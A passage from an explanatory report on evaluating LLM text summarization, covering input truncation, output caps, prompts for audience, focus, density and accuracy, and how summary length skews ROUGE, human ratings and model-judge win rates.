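None of these settings guarantees a minimum length. OpenAI's API has no minimum-token setting and leaves that to the prompt.

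### When the source is too long

Input limits can do more harm than output limits, because a model can write a fluent summary of half a document. Where the text is cut off affects how easy the problem is to notice.

Anthropic's API returns an error if the prompt exceeds the context window. If the prompt fits but leaves too little space for the reply, recent Claude models accept it and stop when the window is full. The stop reason is then `model_context_window_exceeded`, so a program that checks only for `max_tokens` will miss the truncation.

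Chat websites can be less transparent. Some, including Claude's, can drop the oldest part of a long chat to make room for new messages. If a user pastes a report at the start of the conversation and asks for another summary much later, the model may no longer have the whole report.

The easiest cuts to miss are those researchers make before sending the text to the model. BART can read only 1,024 tokens, or about 800 English words, so researchers who use it on longer documents must shorten them or select passages. This does limited harm with news articles, many of which are short and put the main points first, unlike stories and meeting transcripts.

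Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT for Query or Aspect-based Text Summarization*, asked ChatGPT for summaries that answered a question or covered a particular topic, and compared its scores with published results from fine-tuned systems. ChatGPT could take in about 5,000 tokens at the time, but stories in one of the datasets, SQuALITY, averaged 6,052, so the researchers cut the stories to fit, as the developers of the fine-tuned system had done.

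An average story would lose about a sixth of its text at ChatGPT's limit and five-sixths at BART's limit of 1,024 tokens. A comparison can therefore be very unequal even when both systems receive truncated input, so a paper needs to give the number of tokens each system read.

Some questions concerned parts of the story that ChatGPT never received. When it replied that it couldn't answer, Yang and colleagues discarded the example. A fine-tuned summariser always writes a summary, which is then scored. If the published results for the fine-tuned system covered the whole test set, as seems likely, dropping those examples gave ChatGPT an easier test. ChatGPT scored 37.02 on ROUGE-1, against 38.20 for the fine-tuned system.

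Their results on QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts averaging 9,070 tokens, show how much the choice of input can matter. In one test, they split each transcript in two and had ChatGPT extract the relevant material from each half, then summarise the extracts. In the other, they gave it only the passages human annotators marked as relevant, which averaged 2,505 tokens.

| Input | ChatGPT, ROUGE-1 | Fine-tuned system, ROUGE-1 |
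|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, reduced by the system | 28.34 | 32.29 |
| Passages chosen by annotators | 36.83 | 36.06 |

ChatGPT gained 8.5 points from the better input and moved from four points behind the fine-tuned system to slightly ahead, although it stayed well behind on ROUGE-L. The gain is large, but the small lead is weak evidence of a real difference between the systems because the test used only 100 examples per dataset.

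Current chat models would not need any of this preparation. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of 1 million tokens, enough for more than 100 of these transcripts, although Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the input grows. In a comparison between a 2026 chat model and BART, the 1,024-token limit will usually affect only BART.

### How caps distort a comparison

A truncated summary can score higher or lower than the complete one, because ROUGE scoring does not account for whether a summary is finished. In the ROUGE example near the beginning, "Two men were arrested in Leeds on Friday" had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.71 against the reference "Police arrested two men in Leeds". If a cap had removed "on Friday", F1 would have risen to 0.83, because neither word matched the reference. If the cap had left only "Two men were", F1 would have fallen to 0.44.

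Giving every model the same cap doesn't make the test fair. Suppose one model's tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word in the test language and another's uses 2. A cap of 130 tokens then allows the first model 100 words and the second 65. The gap can be far wider with reasoning models. Under a cap of 500 tokens, a model that reasons for 100 tokens has 400 left for the summary, while one that reasons for 490 has 10, so the scores would partly measure how briefly each model reasons.

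A fairer method is to give every model the same length instruction in words and set each cap high enough that almost no summary reaches it. Any summary that does reach it should be regenerated with a higher cap. Discarding these summaries would remove the longest outputs and perhaps the articles that were hardest to summarise briefly.

The few published caps found for this report vary widely. GPT-2's cap in 2019 was 100 tokens, or about 80 words, which is more than the typical CNN/DailyMail reference but less than an average three-sentence summary from Llama 3. Liu and Demberg's study of summary style used a cap of 512 tokens, or about 400 words, which would seldom cut off a short summary. Yang and colleagues worked manually on the ChatGPT website, where users can't set a cap.

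When a paper doesn't state its cap, readers may still be able to infer it from any released outputs. Many summaries with exactly the same number of tokens, or a large share that end without punctuation, strongly suggest truncation. With a reasoning model, these signs can disappear because the hidden tokens use up a different amount of the cap each time, so the visible texts break off at different lengths. In that case, only the stop reasons and token counts recorded during the experiment can show how many summaries were incomplete.

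## Asking for a style, an audience or a focus

A program can count the words in a summary more easily than it can check whether the summary suits a lay reader or focuses on the right person. Researchers judge these qualities with readability formulas, people's preferences and close reading, and their conclusions depend partly on which of these they choose.

### Lay readers and experts

Liu and Demberg (2023), in *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo to summarise research papers from the journal eLife for lay readers and for experts. The dataset already had human summaries for both audiences, so they could see how much the two kinds of summary normally differ. They ran the tests between February and April 2023, at a temperature of 0 and with an output cap of 512 tokens. Some later papers cite the study as Pu and Demberg, the names on its first version.

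Their main measure was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 59.6, and one extra syllable in every ten words lowers the score to 51.2. A score of 60 to 70 suits readers aged about 13 to 15, according to *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of chatbots' advice on pregnancy.

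| Summaries | Lay | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 52.4 | 23.2 | 29 |
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 37.4 | 30.4 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, with one human example | 49.2 | 28.9 | 20 |

When given only an instruction, ChatGPT wrote lay summaries that were easier to read than its expert ones, but the gap was about a quarter of that between human-written lay and expert summaries. Adding seven words to every sentence, with no other change, would shift the readability score by as much as ChatGPT's gap.

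A better adjective would not have closed the gap. Liu and Demberg first tried twelve wordings on 500 papers and picked "layman" and "expert" for the full test because those two moved the scores in the right direction.

| Lay wording | Score | Expert wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| layman | 37.26 | difficult-to-comprehend | 28.95 |
| easy-to-comprehend | 36.59 | complicated | 29.05 |
| general audience | 35.86 | expert | 29.89 |
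| simplified and understandable | 35.48 | comprehensive and detailed | 31.62 |
| simple | 31.92 | in-depth | 34.37 |
| straightforward | 31.74 | technical | 36.65 |

"Technical" summaries scored as easier to read than "simple" ones on Flesch Reading Ease. The Dale-Chall score, which compares a text's words with a list of common ones, rated the "technical" summaries the hardest of all twelve kinds. They probably used short but unfamiliar words, which Flesch Reading Ease treats as easy. Neither formula measures whether a summary explains its terms.

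### What an example adds

Liu and Demberg suggest that ChatGPT lacked information about how strongly to adapt its writing, since "layman" asks for simpler text without specifying how much simpler. To test this, they put one paper and its human-written summary in the prompt and asked the model to learn from the example. The gap between lay and expert summaries nearly tripled, mostly because the lay summaries became much easier to read.

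They report no significant change on the other two readability measures, but their figures suggest some improvement there too. On the Coleman-Liau index, which uses word and sentence length and scores harder texts higher, the lay summaries' score fell from 14.78 to 13.26, about two-thirds of the way to the human score of 12.46.

An example in the prompt can also restrain a model that adapts too much. In a second experiment, Liu and Demberg had ChatGPT rewrite single sentences in a formal or informal style. On one half of the dataset, people's formal sentences scored 18.70 for variety of vocabulary and their informal ones 15.20. ChatGPT's formal sentences scored 31.68 without an example and 19.22 with one.

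ChatGPT sometimes changed the meaning of a sentence when it changed the style. Where a person had written that a singer was "a poor vocalist", ChatGPT wrote that she did not possess the ability to sing. Liu and Demberg found that the meaning changed noticeably in about 18% of a small sample of sentences.

They also checked the names in the eLife summaries against the papers. Precision here is the share of a summary's names that the paper supports, and recall is the share of the paper's names that the summary includes. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the first summary for the other audience, then rewrite the result for the original audience.

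| Summary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human, lay | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, lay | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, lay, after two rewrites | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Human, expert | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, expert | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| ChatGPT, expert, after two rewrites | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Liu and Demberg conclude that repeated rewriting adds unsupported names, but the increase was small, from 25% to 26% of names in the lay summaries and from 10% to 12% in the expert ones. The loss of names that belonged there was larger, at least in the lay summaries. An unsupported name is not always a mistake, since 22% of the names in the human lay summaries also had no match in the paper, and some of those may be background that a lay reader needs.

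The example is the most useful part of this study for anyone who wants a consistent style. The town council from the earlier newsletter prompt could add an article and its summary from a past issue to the prompt, which would show the usual level of difficulty better than the word "simple".

### Do newer models adapt more?

Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and Demberg's test on a 2026 model, but studies with other texts and prompts suggest that newer models can write differently for two very different audiences. They still seem to have trouble with smaller differences between audiences.

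*PERCS* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and two open models on biomedical summaries for four groups, from laypeople to medical experts. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's lay summaries scored 11.99 on the Coleman-Liau index and Gemini's expert summaries scored 18.03. This six-point gap is slightly larger than the human gap for eLife and much larger than ChatGPT's 2023 gap of about one point. But it is between two different models on different source texts, and the examples in the prompt probably account for part of it.

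*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) is a harder test because it asks for several versions of the same answer, each more complex than the last. It used scientific questions and five models, including GPT-5.1. All five reliably made the text more complex between the lower levels. Between the higher levels, most models' complexity measures moved in the right direction little more often than chance. Other audience labels gave similar results.

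Models may also write in a difficult style by default. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared one-line summaries of scientific papers by people and by models, including Llama 4. On all seven readability measures, the models' summaries were harder to read than both the human summaries and the papers' abstracts. In *Classroom AI* (2026), a study of teaching material, no single prompt consistently produced text at the intended school grade, and models tended to write above it.

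A readability score is only a stand-in for understanding. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding directly. It gave 50 lay people health summaries, some written by experts in a fixed form and others personalised by a model in an interactive setting. Readers understood the personalised summaries better and rated them more highly. The two kinds differed in several ways, so the gain may not come from style alone. Personalising could also introduce invented facts or reinforce readers' existing beliefs.

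### Asking for a person, a topic or an answer

Asking for a focus changes what a summary contains as well as how it reads. The easiest focus to ask for is a person or thing named in the text. Goyal and colleagues took the 100 CNN articles from their main experiment, picked two names at random from each, and asked GPT-3 for a summary "focusing on" each name. They compared the results with those of CTRLSum, a version of BART trained to accept keywords.

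Three people judged each pair of summaries, and a majority preferred GPT-3's to CTRLSum's for nearly 70% of the 200 article-name combinations. The judges said GPT-3's summaries put the information about the person in context and were more coherent. For an article about classified documents, GPT-3 first explained the situation and then said what the former attorney general William Barr thought of it, while CTRLSum's summary read like a list of unconnected facts.

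Broad topics were harder. Goyal and colleagues call these "aspects", categories that apply to many articles, such as "who is a defendant or under investigation?" The model has to work out which people in the text belong to the category, even though the word "defendant" may never appear. For one article, GPT-3 named Donald Trump, the FBI, the Department of Justice and Sandy Berger, but only Trump was correct. It correctly answered another question, about the defendant's reaction. CTRLSum failed on both, apparently because it chose sentences with similar words, such as "defenders". The researchers read examples of these summaries but ran no preference test on them, so the evidence is much weaker than for names.

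Yang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on news articles with 50 possible topics and short Reddit posts with seven. On the news articles, ChatGPT scored 32.54 on ROUGE-1 and the fine-tuned system scored 31.78. On the Reddit posts, ChatGPT scored only 20.81, against 26.19 for the fine-tuned system, even with one worked example in the prompt.

Length may explain some of the Reddit result. The references averaged 27 tokens, so the prompt asked for a summary "within one short sentence", but ChatGPT's summaries were still considerably longer. Without that instruction, some were about as long as the posts. A narrow topic doesn't by itself produce a short summary. On the news articles, where the prompt gave a topic but no length, ChatGPT's summaries were about 2.4 times as long as the references.

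ROUGE is also a poor test of focus. A general summary of an article shares many words with a summary of one of its topics, so ChatGPT could have scored fairly well while ignoring the topic. A better check would compare each summary with the references for several topics from the same article. If the model followed the instruction, its summary should match the reference for the requested topic best.

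Retkowski and Waibel cite both studies as evidence that models handle keywords and aspects well but have more trouble with numerical limits. The preference test supports the first claim for names. For aspects, Goyal and colleagues' examples were mixed, and Yang and colleagues had no human ratings. Both studies also tested models from 2022 and early 2023, and current models may well handle a category like "defendant" easily.

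### Asking for more detail in the same space

Another kind of request concerns density, or how much information a summary packs into its length. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, developed a prompt for this called Chain of Density and tested it with GPT-4 on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. A single prompt makes the model write five summaries in a row:

1. The model writes about 80 words that are deliberately vague, with fillers such as "this article discusses".
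2. It lists one to three entities (people, places, numbers and other specific details) that the summary lacks. Each must be relevant to the main story, new to the summary, present in the article and no longer than five words.
3. It rewrites the summary at the same length, adding these entities and keeping all the earlier ones.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has five versions.

To make room for more detail, the model has to merge sentences and cut empty phrases. The first version of a summary of a motor race opened with the statement that the article discussed an incident between two drivers. The fifth version gave the lap, both cars, the penalty and the names of four more drivers.

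The table gives density as entities per token. Four of the researchers read the five versions of each article's summary and picked the best. GPT-4 rated each version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Tokens | Density | First-place votes | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
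| 4 | 69 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 prompt | 70 | 0.122 | – | – | – |
| Human reference | 60 | 0.151 | – | – | – |

GPT-4 kept the length nearly constant while almost doubling the number of entities, but coherence ratings fell with every step. In one case, to save space, the model attached a television director's name to the cyberattack he had confirmed, which made the sentence awkward.

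Adams and colleagues conclude that people prefer summaries denser than those from an ordinary prompt and nearly as dense as human ones. They base this on the median choice, the third version, which is close in density to the human references. But the voters never saw the ordinary summaries. The most popular version was the second, which was only slightly denser than an ordinary summary, and the first was bad by design. (They write that three of the four voters chose the first version most often, but the figures they quote belong to the second.) The voters also agreed very little, with a kappa of 0.112 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

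The prompt still works well for producing summaries of similar length but different density, which readers can choose between. For everyday use, the votes suggest stopping after one or two rounds of additions.

### Asking for accuracy

Adding "be accurate" to a prompt seems sensible, especially for scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, a study of 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for summaries that made broader claims than their sources.

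They counted three changes that a summary might make: turning a result about the participants into a general statement about a whole group, turning the past tense into the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, for example, a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which leaves out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

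The models received three prompts. The simple one asked only for a summary. The systematic one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The study measured the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one broad conclusion. Among the abstracts themselves, the figure was 20%.

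| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in five of the six models. Across all the summaries of abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The paper describes this as "about twice as likely", but this treats odds as probabilities. If half the summaries had broad conclusions with the simple prompt, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise the share to 66%. The combined result only just met the study's threshold for significance, although the increase for DeepSeek is too large to be explained by chance.

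Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Its excess over the original abstracts fell from 11 percentage points to 4, but this difference of seven summaries in a hundred could easily be chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't define accuracy, so a model could treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate short version of the trial's result. An instruction to keep the past tense, the group studied, the dose and the duration would leave less to interpretation. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add a request for the past tense to users' prompts, but they did not measure its effect.

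Their definition of overgeneralisation is strict enough to include writing "is associated" where the abstract has "was associated", though many readers would see no difference. They also didn't judge whether the broader claim was true. Even so, models did worse than experts on the same measure. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by three OpenAI and DeepSeek models as in those by the specialists who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

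The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. The researchers used most of the newer models through their websites, where they couldn't see or set the temperature, so some of the apparent decline from older to newer models may come from the settings.

None of these ten models is current, and later results are hard to compare with theirs. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers about research papers from each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models were answering specific questions, and the check did not cover changes of tense or scope.

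Simplifying a text for lay readers makes this kind of error harder to avoid, because qualifications often make a sentence difficult. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), experts edited simplified summaries written by GPT-4o-mini. In the examples described, their edits preserved technical terms and the strength of the claims. Automatic scores were generally higher for the unedited versions, which stayed closer to the source's wording, so those scores would be a poor guide to whether a simplified summary overstates a result.

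### Several requirements at once

Real requests often combine a topic, a format and a length. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) built a test set of such requests called InstruSum. They chose BBC articles of 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote 100 requirements a reader might have, such as the history of a gold mine in bullet points, or public objections to a law, grouped by who raised them.

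Crowd workers ranked five summaries for each request. Four came from OpenAI models, and the fifth was a model's summary that the researchers had corrected by hand. In the table, 5 is the best possible score in the first three columns, and the last column shows the share of summaries without factual errors.

| System | Overall | Nothing missing | Nothing irrelevant | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
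| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 71% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 86% |
| Corrected by hand | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 86% |

Earlier studies had rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about equally on general summaries, but GPT-4 was clearly better when summaries had to meet these requirements. Factual errors were also far more common. Text-davinci-002 made them in 36% of these summaries, compared with 1–2% of general news summaries in the earlier work by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues.

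The format a prompt asks for can cause an error. A timeline calls for dates, and in one about a Ford engine plant, GPT-4 wrote "September 2021" where the article said only "in September". The condition "if the article states them" in the newsletter prompt guards against this.

The researchers concluded that leaving out irrelevant material was the hardest part, because it was the only quality on which the corrected summaries beat GPT-4's. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is 0.15 points and the corrected summaries had started from the output of three different models.

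Model judges had trouble with these requests as well. GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (0.28 against 0.44 for overall quality, where 1 is full agreement). It also rated the much longer summaries from some Llama 2 models above its own, and a separate check found that length influenced its choices more than people's.

Each added requirement makes a summary more likely to fail at least one. If a model meets each of four requirements 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will meet all four in 66% of its summaries (0.9⁴). Requirements can also conflict. A summary that has to keep most of the source's exact words can't be simplified much, and a very short one may have no room for the explanations a lay reader needs.

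Models have further problems with longer documents. *Sci2Pol* (2025) asked leading models to turn research papers into policy briefs, with a prescribed purpose and style for each section. The models drifted towards general popular-science prose. They put methods in the findings section, and recommendations in the section meant to describe the problem. They also had trouble with length, either reducing complicated results to vague statements or padding the text with explanations that had no basis in the paper.

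One response is to correct the summary one requirement at a time. The first prompt in *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) specifies an exact number of words, a topic, a speaker, a share of words to copy verbatim and a level of detail. If the summary has the wrong length, a follow-up prompt specifies only the right length and includes the earlier exchange. A correction can easily break another requirement, since changing the length usually changes the share of copied words too. A program therefore needs to check every requirement again after each revision.

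Recent tests make such checks explicit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) splits each InstruSum request into a length range, names to include, phrases to avoid and a style, and scores the content separately. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has 14 kinds of request, including telegraphic, bureaucratic and conversational styles and plain language for foreign learners. Each example uses only one kind, so the results can show which styles a model handles poorly but not how well it combines requests.

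Checking content separately is especially important when a prompt asks for a particular reading level. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews several studies in which models moved towards the requested level but often missed it or changed the meaning. Its own design combines several readability measures into one target and adds a test of faithfulness to the source. Without that test, a program that revises the text until it meets the target could do so by deleting whatever was hard to explain.

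## How summary length changes the scores

Two summaries of the same article can be equally accurate and still get very different scores because one is longer. Length affects word-overlap scores, human ratings and the choices of model judges, though not always in the same direction. A longer summary has room for more facts, so part of the difference in scores can reflect better content, and a correction for length may remove that part too.

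### The arithmetic of ROUGE-1

Let m be the number of matching words, c the number of words in the system's summary (the candidate) and r the number in the reference. Precision is m ÷ c and recall is m ÷ r, so

F1 = 2 × (m/c) × (m/r) ÷ (m/c + m/r) = 2m ÷ (c + r)

Take a reference of 23 words, the typical length in XSum, and two candidates:

| Candidate | Matching words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
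|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 60 words | 15 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The longer summary covers more of the reference but scores 14 points lower, because its 35 extra words bring only three more matches.

A summary also can't match more words than the reference contains, so when c is larger than r, the highest possible F1 is 2r ÷ (c + r). This is 46 ÷ 83, or 0.55, for the 60-word summary and 0.96 for the 25-word summary.

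Adding words to a summary raises its F1 if the share of added words that match the reference is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.50, more than 25% of the added words have to match. At 0.30, more than 15% have to match, and common words such as "the" and "of" can supply much of that. If a summary is too short, almost any extra text therefore raises its score at first, but further additions lower it once most of the available matches are used up.

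*Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) shows this peak with a chat model. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo example summaries of a chosen length, and the model wrote summaries of roughly that length. As the average length rose from 6.8 words to 10.6, ROUGE-1 rose from 70.1 to 75.5, but at 16.3 words it fell to 67.7. Llama 2's scores followed the same pattern.

### ChatGPT with and without a word limit

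In *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a word limit with the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo on the full test sets of four datasets. One prompt set no length, and the other set a maximum number of words close to the average length of the reference summaries.

| Dataset | Limit | Reference, words | ChatGPT, no limit | ChatGPT, limit | Over the limit |
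|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 56 | 55.0 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 87.7% |
| XSum | 25 | 21.1 | 74.3 | 55.8 | 83.4% |
| SAMSum | 20 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 23.0 | 56.4% |
| DialogSum | 20 | 19.1 | 51.6 | 23.7 | 66.6% |

ChatGPT exceeded the limit 73.5% of the time on average. On the two dialogue sets it usually overshot by only a few words, but its XSum summaries were still more than twice as long as requested. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, next to the best published results for fine-tuned systems at the time:

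| Dataset | ChatGPT, no limit | ChatGPT, limit | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 35.96 | 35.81 | 47.16 |
| XSum | 23.33 | 26.67 | 48.12 |
| SAMSum | 36.60 | 38.83 | 53.73 |
| DialogSum | 30.06 | 34.87 | 46.26 |

The limit raised the score on the three datasets with short references. On CNN/DailyMail, where it shortened the average summary by only about seven words, the score barely changed.

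The formula for the ceiling explains much of the gap on XSum. With the average lengths from the first table, the ceiling without a limit is 2 × 21.1 ÷ (74.3 + 21.1), or about 44 points. The fine-tuned system scored 48.12. ChatGPT could hardly have caught up at that length even if every summary had contained every word of its reference. (This is approximate, because individual lengths vary around the averages.)

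The F1 scores can also be used to estimate how many words in each summary matched the reference. On DialogSum, summaries averaging 51.6 words scored 30.06, which implies about 10.6 matching words each, and summaries averaging 23.7 words scored 34.87, which implies about 7.5. The shorter summaries recovered less of the reference but scored almost five points higher because they left out words that didn't match. The gain is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT had become better at finding the main points.

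Human annotators preferred ChatGPT's summaries to those of a system that outscored it. Laskar and colleagues took 50 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and showed two annotators ChatGPT's summary of each article next to one from SummaReranker, the fine-tuned system with the best scores on both datasets. The summaries appeared in random order, and the annotators didn't know which system had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's summary for 78% of the CNN/DailyMail articles and 92% of the XSum articles.

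Laskar and colleagues conclude that models like ChatGPT may need a new metric. Their result is good evidence that an 11-point or 20-point deficit in ROUGE-1 doesn't mean readers will like the summaries less. It is weaker evidence about writing quality, because they didn't match the summaries for length. A system trained on XSum writes about one sentence, while ChatGPT averaged 56 or 74 words depending on the prompt, and the annotators were asked to consider informativeness among other criteria. The annotators were also co-authors. Laskar and colleagues didn't report how far length explained the annotators' choices, which Goyal and colleagues did check in their preference test.

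### Correcting ROUGE for length

Until about 2015, researchers usually compared summaries of the same length and reported ROUGE recall. Neural systems then began to generate summaries without a target length, and researchers switched to F1, arguing that it penalises long summaries. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) tested this in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* by having four systems write CNN/DailyMail summaries of different lengths. As length increased, F1 rose steeply and then declined slowly. Longer summaries did score worse above 100 words, but the 16 published systems they examined averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which extra length generally raised the score.

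Even random text benefited. Sentences picked at random from the article scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points from length alone. Sun and colleagues therefore propose dividing by that baseline:

normalised score = system's F1 ÷ F1 of random sentences with the same average length

A score of 1.35 means that the system did 35% better than random selection. The table shows four of the 16 systems.

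| System | Words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up abstractive system | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Extractive system | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| The extractive system, with its sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |

Compressing the extracted sentences seemed to make the summaries much worse when they were scored on plain F1. After normalising for length, the compressed version rose from joint 13th to third, while a summary made of the article's first three sentences fell from fourth to 11th. The bottom-up system did well on both measures, so length can't explain its lead.

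The ratio used for this correction can favour systems that write short summaries because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it is easier to beat a random baseline by a large margin when both summaries are short. The correction also uses one average length per system, so it treats a system that always writes 60 words the same as one that alternates between 20 and 100.

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, examined 14 automatic metrics, including several forms of ROUGE. They grouped summaries by the lengths of the article and the reference, then compared shorter and longer summaries within each group. Scores on most metrics rose with summary length. The longer summaries may simply have been better. To test this, the researchers also paired each reference with a summary of some other article, so that longer summaries were no better than short ones.

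In the shuffled data, ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail still rose by 0.46 points for every ten percentiles of length, compared with 0.72 points for the real pairs. Roughly two-thirds of the effect on that dataset was therefore unrelated to how well a summary covered its article. BERTScore fell with length in the shuffled data, so the direction of the bias depends on the metric. All of these summaries came from fine-tuned models. Chat-model summaries several times longer than the reference are well past the length at which F1 peaks, so extra words lower F1.

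Guo and Vosoughi's own correction uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model that here predicts a score from the system and the lengths of the article, reference and summary. It makes two predictions for each summary, one at its actual length (A) and one at the reference's length (B). The adjusted score is

adjusted = s − α × s × (A − B) ÷ A

where s is the original score and α sets how much of the difference to remove. Suppose a summary scores 0.40, with A at 0.38 and B at 0.35. With α at 0.25, the value that worked best, the adjusted score is 0.392.

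They tested the corrections on 14 systems by comparing each metric's ranking with people's ratings of coherence. The table gives Kendall's tau for each comparison.

| Metric | Unadjusted | Bayesian network | Linear regression | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
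| Average of all 14 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The Bayesian network did best on average, but it lowered the agreement between human ratings and ROUGE-1, one of the most widely reported scores, from 0.36 to 0.30. With only 14 systems compared, that drop amounts to about three pairs of systems changing order, so it may be chance. The researchers also chose the best α using the same systems they report, which inflates the results of both adjustable methods. Coherence is an odd standard for judging ROUGE, which measures shared content rather than how well the sentences fit together.

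### Length in human ratings

Length can also affect people's ratings. Sun and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries from six systems on 60 news articles. The correlation between a system's average summary length and its informativeness rating was 0.96. In a second test, the summaries were the opening sentences of each article, cut off at different points. As the average length rose from 38 words to 92.5, informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7. Ratings for verbosity showed no clear trend. Asking only about informativeness therefore favours longer summaries, and adding a question about wasted words doesn't offset that advantage.

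*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes instructions that told raters how to account for length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters were to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that budget, and say which writer had used their budget better. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on the ratings in that project. The method only requires a change to the instructions, but it depends on raters setting aside the extra facts in the longer summary, and it is hard to check whether they do.

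### Length bias in model judges

In Zarei and colleagues' study, judges usually picked the longer of two first drafts, but this result can't show whether they liked the length itself or the extra facts in the longer draft.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of quality with two tests. In the first, the judge compares an answer with an expanded version that is no better. In the second, it compares a complete answer with a truncated one, so the longer text is better. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer text both times.

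Three of the five judges favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. They also picked the complete answer in 88–100% of the truncation tests. Claude slightly favoured the unexpanded answers (−0.12) and still picked the complete one 96% of the time. A preference for longer text can therefore reflect both bias and good judgement, in proportions that vary by judge.

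### Length-controlled win rates

A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to a baseline's. AlpacaEval, a popular test from 2023, computes it over 805 general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that telling models to be as concise as possible, or to answer with as much detail as possible, could easily change their win rates.

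| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Standard | Standard, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
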